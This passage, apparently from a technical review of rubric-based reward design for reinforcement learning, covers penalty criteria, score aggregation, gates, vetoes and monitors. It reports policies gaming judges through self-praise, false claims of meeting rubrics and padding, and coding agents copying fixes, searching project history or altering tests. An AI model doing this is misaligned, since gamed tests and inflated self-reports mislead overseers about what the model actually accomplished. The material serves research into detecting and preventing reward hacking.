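He et al. added two criteria to every rubric. One requires the response to be clean, "without any weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation", and the other requires it to be complete, "so that the last sentence of the response is not cut off". The reward is all-or-nothing, so a response that fails either criterion receives zero.

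He and colleagues report that the two criteria fully solved the problem, but their ablation of the criteria is only qualitative. Their example is a request for number jokes for a kindergarten class. The policy trained without the criteria followed its jokes with notes about the requirements they met, then revised one joke and repeated the whole set. The policy trained with them wrote five jokes and stopped. The paper doesn't report how often either policy added such notes or repeated its answer. Its numerical ablation compares ways of combining criteria, with scores of 58.1% for an all-or-nothing reward, 53.6% for the share of criteria met and 55.7% for a mixture.

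They also trained a better judge, which makes it harder to tell how much the two criteria contributed. The new judge's agreement with human labels, measured by F1, was 0.728, up from 0.515 for the original, which they found easier to fool.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) looked for exploits in attempts from their first training runs that had received unusually high rewards. They then wrote a separate check for praise of the user's question at the start of an answer and for praise of the answer itself. An answer with either scores zero, whatever its other merits.

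Their wording leaves the judge much less to interpret than "weird artifacts" does. The judge isolates the first sentence and looks for praise of the user's question. "This is a great question" counts, but "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" does not, because it praises the field. For self-evaluation, the instructions list typical sentence patterns and give examples of what to flag and what to leave alone. "Physics is an objective science" is acceptable because it evaluates physics, not the response.

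Scoring a response zero for a polite opening is a severe penalty, but a policy can easily avoid it. Huang and colleagues say that the check prevented sudden jumps in reward and allowed longer, more stable training. They publish no comparison with a run without the check, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

A policy could still praise itself in words that the patterns don't cover. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy increasingly claimed that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when the required derivation or explanation was missing. The researchers measured how much these claims had inflated the scores by having another judge regrade the suspicious answers and quote supporting text for criteria about content. Requiring quotes removes the benefit of the claim instead of punishing particular phrases. An answer that says "the derivation above is complete" earns nothing for the derivation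 unless the judge can quote one.

### When the sign reverses

A judge can recognise a fault and still return the wrong verdict. OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians, and it contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Some criteria describe undesirable content and carry negative points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded Google's AI-written health summaries against 41,180 HealthBench criteria, 12,218 of which (30%) described content to avoid.

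The judge reports whether an answer "meets" each criterion. It should mark a safe answer "not met" on "Tells the user to stop taking lisinopril", which scores −5. But a judge may take "met" to mean that the answer is acceptable. The safe answer would then get −5 and the harmful one 0, so training would favour the harmful one.

HealthBench's grading instructions, which *JHealthBench-L* (2026) reproduces, are meant to prevent this mistake. The judge sees the number of points next to each criterion, including the minus sign. A worked example shows that a good response should get "false" on an undesirable criterion such as "Is overly verbose".

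A rubric can mix up criteria that describe faults with criteria that describe correct behaviour, as the pitfall criteria of Gunjal and colleagues do. One medical pitfall, worth −1 point, begins "Does not mention the risks", which describes a fault. A science pitfall, also worth −1 point, is worded as a rule that the answer "must not" make a certain assumption, which describes correct behaviour. If the minus sign is taken literally, an answer that obeys the science pitfall loses a point. When Gunjal and colleagues scored the criteria separately and added up the scores in training, they replaced these numbers with +0.9 for every pitfall. That suits the science pitfall, but the medical pitfall, taken literally, then rewards an answer for leaving out the risks.

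Their instructions also required every medical pitfall to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". A "Does not mention" pitfall penalises an omission, so it works much like a positive criterion and adds to the incentive for the policy to include more. Either problem might help explain why the pitfalls made no difference in the ablation, though the rubrics in that experiment covered other prompts.

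One remedy is to write every criterion so that "yes" is always the good answer. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, phrases each pitfall as something the answer avoids. *QUBRIC* (2026) compares a weaker response with a stronger one and turns the weaker one's flaws into descriptions of correct behaviour.

A positively phrased criterion can give an answer credit just for avoiding a fault, unless the scoring rule prevents it. In *V-Rubrics*, a pitfall criterion can only cancel credit from other criteria. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) follows the same principle, on the grounds that rewarding a policy for avoiding an exploit would create a new target for it to exploit.

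A simple test can find many polarity errors before training starts. *EvidenceAgentBench* gives the judge an empty answer and requires a verdict of "not met" on every criterion. "Does not mention the risks" and "must not assume" would both fail this test because an empty answer meets them. If a rubric phrases its guards positively, an empty answer should instead meet every guard and no other criterion.

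### How well judges handle negation

Correct wording helps only if it affects the judge's verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 HealthBench conversations by keeping each answer fixed and reversing the criterion's meaning. The judge changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for answers from Gemma and 32.2% for answers from LLaMA.

Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been correct. Suppose the reversal turned "Explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure" into "Explains that ibuprofen can lower blood pressure". An answer that doesn't mention blood pressure fails both, so the judge should give the same verdict each time. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers checked the pairs by hand, but the result measures the judge's errors accurately only if the two criteria in each pair are true opposites.

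Judges also respond to the numbers attached to a criterion. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026), researchers reversed the numbering of a rating scale but kept the description of each level. They converted the resulting ratings back and compared them with ordinary repeat ratings by the same judge. The reversal affected every judge to some degree. The experiment didn't use negative points, but it is a reason to test whether a visible minus sign influences the verdict.

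A judge's overall accuracy doesn't show how well it handles negative criteria. On HealthBench's measure of agreement with physicians, GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 and the average physician scored 0.65. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured 0.62 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These scores are averages over 34 criteria and don't separate desirable content from faults. A developer who relies on negative criteria should have people label a sample of them and calculate the judge's accuracy on that sample alone.

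### Vague and broad prohibitions

A vague criterion can penalise good work even when its sign is correct. A grader applying "Contains unnecessary warnings" might deduct points from an answer for telling the person with the headache when to seek urgent help. "Gives the same warning more than once" penalises the repetition but not the useful warning.

One of Dynalize's counselling penalties has a similar weakness. It applies when a reply introduces an observation with a disclaimer such as "tell me if this misses the mark", which can be padding but can also be a sensible way for a counsellor to check an interpretation. Dynalize instructs the model that writes the penalties to keep them narrow enough to spare normal, high-quality replies, but it has no separate step that tests new penalties on such replies.

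Broad prohibitions can teach a policy to avoid the task. Suppose the headache rubric deducts 8 points for "gives advice that could cause harm", and the judge applies the criterion to any discussion of taking a drug. An answer that explains the blood-pressure risk and suggests paracetamol would score 5 + 3 − 8 = 0, the same as a refusal. With a larger penalty, refusing would score higher. Rewarding only grounding had a similar effect in *From Refuse to Richness*.

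A narrower criterion can penalise a harmful answer without discouraging all answers on the topic. For example, "Recommends ibuprofen without mentioning blood pressure" penalises the dangerous omission but doesn't penalise discussing the drug.

A criterion can also be too specific. Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-5 to examine patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. It rated 54% of the failed criteria as useful, often because they identified an untested edge case or a fix that missed the root cause. It rated the other 46% as being of little use, for reasons such as requiring one particular fix, repeating another criterion or contradicting the request. These figures combine positive and negative criteria.

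Scale AI has independent experts and its own researchers look for criteria that follow the reference solution too closely or penalise an agent unfairly. The experts who write the criteria check that several judges apply them consistently.

### Generic lists and task-specific criteria

Writing criteria for each prompt takes more work than using one list everywhere, but the criteria usually describe quality faults better. Gunjal and colleagues tried using the same four criteria for every prompt, covering accuracy, completeness, concision and usefulness. The resulting policy did worse than those trained on prompt-specific rubrics. They attribute this to the list not covering each prompt's requirements and typical mistakes.

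Even a sensible generic rule can be wrong for a particular task. Raghavendra and colleagues' rules against mass renames and broad refactors suit bug fixes, which rarely need large changes. But tasks in *SWE Atlas* may require restructuring code across many files, and the same rules would then penalise the correct solution.

Anti-exploit criteria are easier to share between prompts. Self-praise, for example, works by influencing the judge, which is the same whether the question is about headaches or chemistry. Published designs largely follow this division.

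| Design | Example of a fault | Scope | Effect of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitfalls (Gunjal and colleagues) | Makes a mistake typical of the question | One prompt | Loses credit |
| HealthBench | Gives undesirable medical content | Mostly one conversation | Negative points |
| Integrity criteria (Raghavendra and colleagues) | Weakens a test | One coding task, in common categories | Loses credit |
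| Anti-patterns (Scale AI) | Deletes a feature instead of moving it | One coding task | Fails the task |
| Added criteria (He and colleagues) | Contains verbose self-evaluation | Every prompt | Zero reward |
| Defence rubric (Huang and colleagues) | Praises the question or itself | All later training stages | Zero reward |

HealthBench uses both approaches. Of the criteria in *Does the Citation Matter?*, 35,028 (85%) applied to a single conversation, and the other 6,152 came from a shared set.

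A shared list of exploits can go out of date as the policy changes. Dynalize retrained its preference model using the faults it had found in counselling replies. A policy trained with the retrained model still learned to exploit it, mostly through faults that were not on the original list.

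## Combining rewards and penalties into one score

A judge returns a separate verdict on each criterion, but the training algorithm needs a single number for each answer. Most developers get that number by adding up weights. The two common formulas differ in how they score a fault that the answer doesn't contain.

### Two weighted sums

The net score subtracts penalties from credits:

net score = (weight of positive criteria met − weight of faults present) ÷ total positive weight

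*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses this formula for its ordinary rubric reward and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1, so a negative score becomes 0. Mahmoud and colleagues define an avoidance score instead, which pays for each fault that is absent:

avoidance score = (weight of positive criteria met + weight of faults avoided) ÷ total weight, ignoring minus signs

In the headache rubric, the positive criteria total 8 points and the negative criteria total 7. The denominator is therefore 8 for the net score and 15 (8 + 7) for the avoidance score.

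| Answer | Net score | Net score, clipped | Avoidance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes both good points, no faults | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only suggests paracetamol | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.667 |
| Makes both good points, but tells the user to stop lisinopril | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.667 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0.467 |
| Only praises itself | −0.25 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Only tells the user to stop lisinopril | −0.625 | 0 | 0.133 |
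| Has both faults and no good points | −0.875 | 0 | 0 |

An empty answer gets 0 under the net score and 7/15 under the avoidance score, which gives it full credit for the guards' share of the total weight.

That difference usually has no effect on training. Let P be the total positive weight, N the total weight of the penalties, C the credit an answer earns and F the weight of the faults it contains. Then

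net score = (C − F) ÷ P

avoidance score = (C + N − F) ÷ (P + N) = P/(P + N) × net score + N/(P + N)

P and N are the same for every answer to a prompt, so for the headache task the avoidance score is always 8/15 of the unclipped net score plus 7/15. GRPO subtracts the group average, which removes the added 7/15, and then divides by the standard deviation, which removes the factor of 8/15. Each answer therefore gets the same advantage under both formulas, and the avoidance score does not increase the incentive to give an empty answer.

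The equivalence no longer holds if the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because the factor P/(P + N) then remains and makes updates smaller for prompts with heavy penalties. It also fails if another rule acts on the raw score. Suppose a rule sets the reward to zero for any answer that tells the user to stop lisinopril. That answer ties with an empty one under the net score but scores 0.467 lower than the empty one under the avoidance score.

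When a rubric has no negative weights, N is zero and the two formulas are identical. The rubrics in Mahmoud and colleagues' data and the medical rubrics in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had no negative weights, so the experiments on them cannot be used to compare the formulas.

### What clipping removes

Clipping the net score at zero hides differences among bad answers. Suppose one of eight attempts at the headache task suggests paracetamol, three are harmless but useless, two contain only self-praise, and two only tell the user to stop taking lisinopril.

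| Answer | Advantage without clipping | Advantage with clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests paracetamol (1) | +1.61 | +2.47 |
| Harmless but useless (3) | +0.51 | −0.35 |
| Only praises itself (2) | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Only tells the user to stop lisinopril (2) | −1.33 | −0.35 |

With clipping, the policy learns to avoid dangerous advice no more strongly than a useless reply. If the paracetamol answer were also missing, all eight rewards would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group.

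When the combined score is clipped at zero, a penalty has its full effect only if the answer has earned at least as much credit as the penalty takes away. Clipping therefore weakens penalties most on hard prompts and early in training, when answers earn little credit. Its advantage is that a clumsy attempt never scores below an empty answer, so penalties can't train the policy to say nothing.

### Why a weight is not the same as influence

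A criterion's effect on the reward also depends on how well the judge recognises it. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's reward gain as the judge's average score for answers that meet the criterion minus its average score for answers that don't. The criterion's effective weight is its written weight times this gain.

For yes-or-no verdicts, the gain is the judge's detection rate minus its false-alarm rate. If the judge correctly flags 60% of the answers that tell the user to stop lisinopril and wrongly flags 10% of the others, the gain is 0.5, so a 5-point penalty acts on average like a 2.5-point penalty. With Mistral-7B as the judge, Fan and colleagues measured an average gain of 0.71, though the gain varied considerably between criteria.

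Correcting for this is hard. Fan and colleagues also had the judge give graded scores, based on how much more likely it was to answer "yes" than "no". Adding up these scores ranked all the answers correctly in 75.3% of groups. When they used the true labels to give every criterion the same gain, that figure fell to 70.3%, partly because scaling up a criterion that the judge recognises poorly also scales up the judge's errors. Yes-or-no verdicts did much worse, at 31.4%, because they produce many ties.

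Their own method leaves the gains unequal but limits how far any one criterion can separate two answers. It estimates typical low and high scores from the group and clips each criterion's score to that range. It gave the best result on WritingBench, a writing benchmark, among the methods they compared as GRPO rewards.

### How easy credits make up for a serious fault

Even with a perfect judge, a sum lets an answer make up for a serious failure with easy points. Suppose the headache rubric also gave 1 point each for mentioning water, rest, sleep, screen breaks and caffeine. An answer that left out the blood-pressure warning could recover all 5 lost points by listing these. An answer that told the user to stop lisinopril could cancel its penalty in the same way.

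*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* explains why training would lead to this behavior. When the score is a sum, the expected reward is the sum of each criterion's weight times the probability that the policy meets it. Raising that probability by ten percentage points always adds a tenth of the criterion's weight to the expected reward, however hard the criterion is. A reminder to drink water takes no medical knowledge, so including one is the easiest way to gain a point.

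Making credits depend on one another changes these incentives. Suppose the policy explains the blood-pressure risk in 20% of its answers and, independently, suggests paracetamol in 90%. The table shows the gain in expected points from raising each probability by ten percentage points, first when the criteria are worth 5 and 3 points separately, then when they are worth 8 points only if both are met.

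| Improvement | Separate credits | Joint credit |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the blood-pressure risk more often | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Suggests paracetamol more often | 0.30 | 0.16 |

Under the joint credit, the policy gains most from fixing what it usually gets wrong.

### Groups with failure clauses

ProRubric, the method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, applies this idea to long rubrics. Before training, a language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups by stage of the task. It then rewrites each group as a short paragraph ending with a failure clause, which states a condition that makes the group fail regardless of what else the answer contains.

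The judge gives each group of criteria a single yes or no. A negative criterion becomes something that must not occur. A group passes if all its criteria hold and the failure clause doesn't apply. Its score is then the combined weight of its criteria, and otherwise zero. The reward is the sum of the group scores divided by the total weight of all groups.

One training prompt comes from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233, and ProRubric turns these criteria into four groups.

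| Group | Weight | The answer fails if it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an emergency | 59 | Doesn't recommend urgent evaluation, omits the advice not to eat or drink, or treats the situation as non-urgent |
| Possible causes | 118 | Gives only harmless explanations, doesn't explain how the two pains may be linked, or states a definite diagnosis |
| Expected tests | 36 | Doesn't outline the examination and tests, or omits CT scans of both areas |
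| Clear communication | 20 | Uses unexplained jargon, or ends without repeating the main safety message |

Nothing can make up for a missing criterion within a group, but the reward is still summed across groups. An answer that fails to recognise the emergency but passes the other three groups therefore earns 174/233, or 75%, of the full reward. The possible causes group carries twice the weight of the emergency group because it had more of the original points.

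### Testing the incentive before training

A developer can find out what a reward encourages without training a policy. ProRubric edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases to imitate what trained policies do, then measured how the reward changed, in points out of 100.

| Edit to the answer | Ordinary sum | Same criteria, grouped word for word | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
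| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend an unnecessary, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

The last row is a control. Since a paraphrase moves the reward by about one point, changes of that size tell the developer little.

Under the ordinary sum, an answer gains 7.3 points by adding a name and loses almost none by leaving out its main advice. Grouping removes the gain from the name but does not fix the second weakness, since leaving out the main advice loses at most 2.2 points under any of the three rewards. Including the unnecessary test lowers the score substantially only under ProRubric, whose failure clauses can cover faults missing from the original criteria.

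The researchers also added correct, relevant material that no criterion asked for. In medicine, this raised the reward by 22.7 points under the ordinary sum. Naming an item raised the reward 32% as much as adding such material under the ordinary sum, and 6% as much under ProRubric. These percentages imply that the extra material raises the ProRubric reward by about 37 points, more than it raises the ordinary sum, so training with ProRubric still strongly encourages long answers.

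The test takes far less compute than a training run and works with any rubric. But it covers only the edits someone thought to try, and it measures what raises the reward, which may differ from what a policy learns.

### What happened in training

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts three times with each reward, using different random seeds. They measured coverage and appropriateness, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations. Appropriateness is the score on HealthBench criteria that groups of physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. These criteria include whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it.

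| Reward | Appropriateness (± spread across seeds) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Ordinary sum | 26.0 ± 2.2 | 32.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 ± 2.7 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 ± 1.8 | 35.1 |
| Whole rubric as one group | 36.9 ± 1.9 | 33.5 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 ± 3.6 | 33.8 |
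| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 ± 0.1 | 34.9 |
| Ordinary sum, half the length limit | 27.1 ± 1.8 | 30.4 |
| Ordinary sum, new weights | 25.3 ± 1.5 | 32.0 |

Training on the ordinary sum lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points. ProRubric recovered 10.8 of those points but still scored well below the untrained model. Its answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 11,700 under the sum and 3,000 before training. When one user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the policy trained on the sum replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, while the ProRubric policy replied with 5,277 and met both.

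The failure clauses had little detectable effect. Removing them lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, which is less than the range of ProRubric's own results across seeds (34.5 to 39.8). The researchers deleted only sentences with explicit failure wording, so the remaining text may have kept some of the clauses' effect.

Rewriting the criteria may not have been necessary in medicine either. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them came close to ProRubric's result, as did what Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had both judged these results and written ProRubric's groups, so a second judge is a useful check. When GPT-5.6-luna scored appropriateness, grouping without rewording got 22.4, implicit aggregation 21.6, ProRubric 20.3 and the ordinary sum 14.4.

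The rewriting mattered more in science, where ProRubric recovered 7.5 points, while word-for-word grouping and the overall score each recovered at most 3.2. Science criteria often require a derivation, and the researchers suggest that a judge struggles to check several such criteria at once unless they are first merged into a coherent description.

### Summing or missing penalties

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline in answer quality to what the rubrics leave out, mainly penalties for errors and padding. ProRubric attributes it to adding rewards and penalties into one score.

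Word-for-word grouping is the cleanest evidence for their view, because it adds no new requirement and changes only how the criteria count. It beat the ordinary sum with every seed, by 14.5, 3.5 and 8.8 points. The single overall score is weaker evidence, because the judge can mark an answer down for padding or a buried warning that no criterion mentions. This method may therefore add some of the missing penalties as well as remove the sum.

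Another ProRubric experiment supports Mahmoud and colleagues. It kept the ordinary sum and added one fixed criterion to every rubric, which required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking.

| Reward | Appropriateness without the added criterion | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| One overall score | 36.7 | 44.1 |

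Adding the criterion to the sum gained 8.2 points, nearly as much as the 8.9 points from word-for-word grouping. Using both changes worked better than using either alone, so the two explanations are compatible. Padding raises the ordinary reward because each addition can earn separate credit and no penalty applies to it.

The gain from the added criterion should be discounted somewhat, because the criterion requires almost the same thing as the physician criteria that measured the result. The researchers don't count it as part of their method for this reason. It also made up between a sixth and a third of the enlarged rubric's weight. That large share might explain why it helped when the two general criteria that Ryu and colleagues tried did not, though the two studies also differ in their models and measures.

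The training judge also applied the criterion crudely. It failed 54.0% of the untrained model's answers, 81.7% after the researchers added rubric terms, and only 57.1% after they deleted the key sentence. The criterion seems to have mainly penalized extra material.

Neither study settles how much negative criteria would help. The evidence from Mahmoud and colleagues is correlational and comes from rubrics with only positive weights. The ProRubric experiments change one thing at a time, but they test negative weights only weakly, because the criteria given −1 in the reweighted sum, which had rewarded needless tests, made up just 2.6% of the total.

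The science rubrics did contain negative weights, and appropriateness still fell by 11.2 points under the sum. It fell by 28.9 points in medicine, measured with the same four general criteria used in every subject. But science rubrics are also shorter than medical ones and ask for different things, and some of their pitfalls describe correct behaviour, which the negative weights may have penalised. In writing, appropriateness rose by 16.0 points under the sum, so a sum can work well, but the researchers do not know why writing was the exception.

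### Credit only for correct answers

A gate prevents other credits from compensating for a failed condition, because they count only if that condition holds. *LongTraceRL* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared training with and without a gate. The policy answered questions that required following a chain of eight facts through about 128,000 tokens of documents. The rubric credit was the share of names along the chain that appeared in the response, divided by the highest share for any response in the group.

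For a correct answer, the reward was

reward = 0.7 + 0.3 × rubric credit

and for a wrong answer it was 0. In the ungated version, a wrong answer could still earn up to 0.3 from the rubric credit.

Suppose all eight attempts in a group give a wrong answer. Without the gate, the attempt that mentions the most names gets the highest advantage, so training encourages the policy to list names from the documents. The gate prevents this by setting all eight rewards to zero, so the group has no effect. The rubric then ranks only correct answers, and favours those that also name the intermediate steps.

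| Reward | Average over five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Before training | 53.3 |
| Correct answer only | 53.7 |
| Rubric credit for every answer | 57.1 |
| Rubric credit for correct answers only | 59.0 |

Lin and colleagues also found that the ungated policy earned a higher total reward in training but gave fewer correct answers and received less rubric credit. Its total was higher because it earned points for wrong answers too.

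Most of the improvement came from the rubric itself. The ungated version gained 3.4 points over rewarding correct answers alone, and the gate added another 1.9. The gate raised the score on three benchmarks, made no difference on a fourth and lowered it on the fifth. Each result comes from the best checkpoint of a run, so part of a difference this small may be chance. The rubric's weight mattered about as much as the gate. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 with the gate in place brought the average back down to 57.1.

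When a task has no single right answer, some criteria can serve as the gate. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) label each criterion as essential or additional and let the judge give full, half or no credit. After adjusting scores within the group, they set the whole reward to zero if the answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more essential criteria. Their method beat rewards based only on the final answer by an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points across 15 benchmarks of questions about images. Yu and colleagues also changed several other parts of the reward, so how much the gate contributed is unknown.

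### Credit that depends on other criteria

Some criteria should apply only if another is met. An answer shouldn't get credit for explaining why paracetamol is safer here unless it recommends paracetamol. Likewise, a penalty for omitting a safety warning about a dose should apply only if the answer gives a dose.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, tested a way to account for such links. Before training, a language model marks which criteria depend on which others and how strongly. During training, the judge gives each criterion a score between 0 and 1, and the method reduces the score of any criterion whose condition is doubtful:

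adjusted score = judge's score × (c + (1 − c) × r)

Here c is the adjusted score of the condition and r is the share of credit that remains if the condition fails. Lv and colleagues set r to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when the criterion applies only if the condition holds. If there are several conditions, the method multiplies the score by one such factor for each.

Suppose the judge gives 0.9 to the explanation of why paracetamol is safer and 0.3 to the recommendation, which is a strong prerequisite for the explanation. The factor is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, so the explanation's score falls to 0.9 × 0.44 ≈ 0.40. A hard gate would reduce it to 0 because the judge rated the recommendation as more likely absent than present.

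Lv and colleagues trained two models with each rule, three times per model, and averaged the scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gates | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Reduced credit | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The hard gates did worse than no gates. They blocked all credit that depended on an unmet condition, but they also removed credit that answers had earned. On human-labelled cases, hard gates kept 23% of the legitimate credit, while reducing the credit instead of removing it kept 65%. When the judge wrongly marks one condition as unmet, the answer loses all the credit that depends on it. If the judge recognises each met condition 85% of the time, a criterion with three conditions loses deserved credit in about 39% of cases.

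A developer can get more than half of the gain without the formula by writing each condition into the criterion that depends on it. For example, one criterion could be "recommends paracetamol and explains why it is safer here." Lv and colleagues rewrote their criteria this way and then used an ordinary sum. Averaged over both models, this scored 70.2, compared with 66.5 for the original criteria and 73.3 for reduced credit.

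These benchmarks mostly measure how well answers satisfy a rubric, and in the medical experiments this kind of score rose while appropriateness fell. Lv and colleagues also had people compare 250 pairs of answers without knowing which rule had produced them. Excluding ties, the raters preferred reduced credit to the ordinary sum in 72.9% of pairs, but they judged how well the answers fitted the rubric, not whether the medical or legal facts were right. Reduced credit also can't supply a criterion that the rubric lacks.

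### Vetoes

A veto sets the whole reward to zero if an answer contains a particular fault. The clipped net score does the same when a penalty is at least as large as the total positive weight. In the headache rubric, an 8-point penalty is large enough to do this.

*CARE* compares a veto with an ordinary deduction for the same kind of fault. During training, a language model looked for exploits in the highest-scoring answer and added criteria against them. In one version, breaking any of these criteria cancelled the reward. In the other, they counted like any other criterion. In a rubric of ten equally weighted criteria, a violation would then remove only a tenth of the reward, and meeting one extra easy criterion could make up for it.

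| Reward for Qwen2.5-7B | Arena-Hard | InfoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rubric only | 2.0 | 81.2 | 2.65 |
| Anti-exploit criteria, averaged in | 3.4 | 80.8 | 2.80 |
| Anti-exploit criteria as vetoes | 5.3 | 82.9 | 2.91 |
| As vetoes, but written without a reference answer | 4.4 | 77.4 | 2.57 |

The veto did better on all three benchmarks, which test how well a model follows instructions and answers difficult requests. The risk, shown in the last row, is that a mistaken criterion can veto an answer just as a correct one can. The model that looked for exploits normally had a good answer for comparison, and people agreed with 99.1% of its decisions. Without that answer, they agreed with only 67.1%, and the trained policy did worse than the original rubric on two of the three benchmarks.

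*RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, uses a milder rule. Its rubric has several dimensions, each with its own criteria. If the agent breaks a non-negotiable criterion, the whole dimension gets a penalty score. The reward is a weighted average of the dimension scores, so high scores on other dimensions can partly offset the penalty.

### Choosing a rule

A sum suits criteria that can substitute for one another. In the headache task, an answer that suggests asking a pharmacist may need less detail about other painkillers, so the suggestion can reasonably make up for the missing detail. A sum also gives the policy something to learn from when most of its answers are poor.

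A gate suits credit that has no value unless something else is right. The gated share in the 42-test example is zero for a partial fix if the patch breaks old behaviour, and *LongTraceRL* gives no credit for the steps towards a wrong answer. The condition should be something the grader can check reliably, such as a test result or a final answer. If only a fallible judge can check it, reducing the credit is safer than removing it.

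A veto suits a fault that no other quality should excuse, as long as the judge almost never reports that fault in answers that don't have it. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of clean answers, about 34% of groups of eight clean answers would contain at least one wrongful veto. A small deduction would do just as much harm if the other seven answers were equally good, but a veto does more harm when the answers vary in quality, because it can push the best answer below the worst.

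Gates and vetoes also leave more groups of answers without any signal. Suppose a rubric has 30 criteria, an answer has a 90% chance of meeting each one, and the reward requires all of them. If the criteria were independent, only about 4% of answers would pass, and about 71% of groups of eight answers would contain no passing answer. The result was similar in the version of ProRubric that treated the whole rubric as one group of criteria, where 63% to 66% of the groups of answers received identical rewards. This version matched the one with several groups of criteria on appropriateness but scored 1.5 points lower on coverage.

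Small groups of related criteria reduce this drawback, as does partial credit. When the judge scored each ProRubric group from 0 to 3 instead of passing or failing it, appropriateness and coverage stayed about the same. A response could then earn some points for partly meeting a group's criteria, but still couldn't earn points for each criterion separately.

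## Penalising exploitation during training

Suppose that on the duration task, the policy finds the maintainers' fix and copies it. The patch is correct, so it passes all 42 tests, and a grader that looks only at the patch must give it full marks. Better tests wouldn't help, because tests check whether the fix is correct, and the fault here is that the policy copied it.

Rewarding a copied answer reinforces everything the policy did to get it, including the search for a ready-made one. That search won't help with a user's new bug, which has none. A judge that reads only the final answer can't detect the copying, even if the rubric has criteria against exploits. Developers therefore use a monitor, which is a program or language model that examines the record of an attempt and flags suspicious steps. They then include a penalty for flagged behaviour in the reward.

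### Which shortcuts pay

The Qwen Team had already removed later commits from its training tasks and blocked network access where a task didn't need it. In *The Verification Horizon*, it used an automated review to find which shortcuts its policy still took. Overall, 60.0% of attempts passed the tests.

| Kind of behaviour | Share of attempts | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a ready-made solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
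| Looking up the fix in outside sources | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Shaping the patch to suit the expected grader | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Changing what the tests expect | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Changing how the tests run | 8.3% | 41.5% |

Attempts that obtained outside help passed more often than average, and all other kinds passed less often. The precautions had probably removed much of the benefit of tampering and history searches. A policy may also tamper mainly when stuck on a hard task, which would lower the pass rate for tampering even if it sometimes worked. These figures therefore show which behaviours correlate with reward but don't measure how much reward each one causes.

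### The Qwen Team's behaviour monitor

For each attempt, the Qwen Team logs the commands, network accesses, version-control operations, files opened and edited, and the final patch. The monitor compares this log with a list of risky patterns. Each entry describes the evidence to look for, the information the behaviour could leak, and how to respond. When an attempt matches a pattern, a penalty on individual tokens (the pieces of text the policy writes) reduces the reward for the shortcut.

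The team updates the list as the policy changes. After each stretch of training, they sample new attempts, favouring those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. An AI agent reviews these attempts for new kinds of shortcut, and the team adds any that recur to the list for the next round. In the counselling run in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, the first penalty was in place by step 5, so this kind of review may need to start almost immediately.

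The Qwen Team trained one policy with the monitor and one without it, then tested both on three benchmarks. A pass counts as clean if the monitor did not flag the attempt.

| Benchmark | Flagged passes | Clean passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 41.35% → 0.70% | 36.49% → 64.98% | 77.84% → 65.68% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 23.76% → 0.84% | 50.73% → 66.33% | 74.49% → 67.17% |
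| SWE-bench Pro | 20.61% → 0.13% | 33.43% → 50.27% | 54.04% → 50.40% |
| Average | 28.57% → 0.56% | 40.22% → 60.53% | 68.79% → 61.09% |

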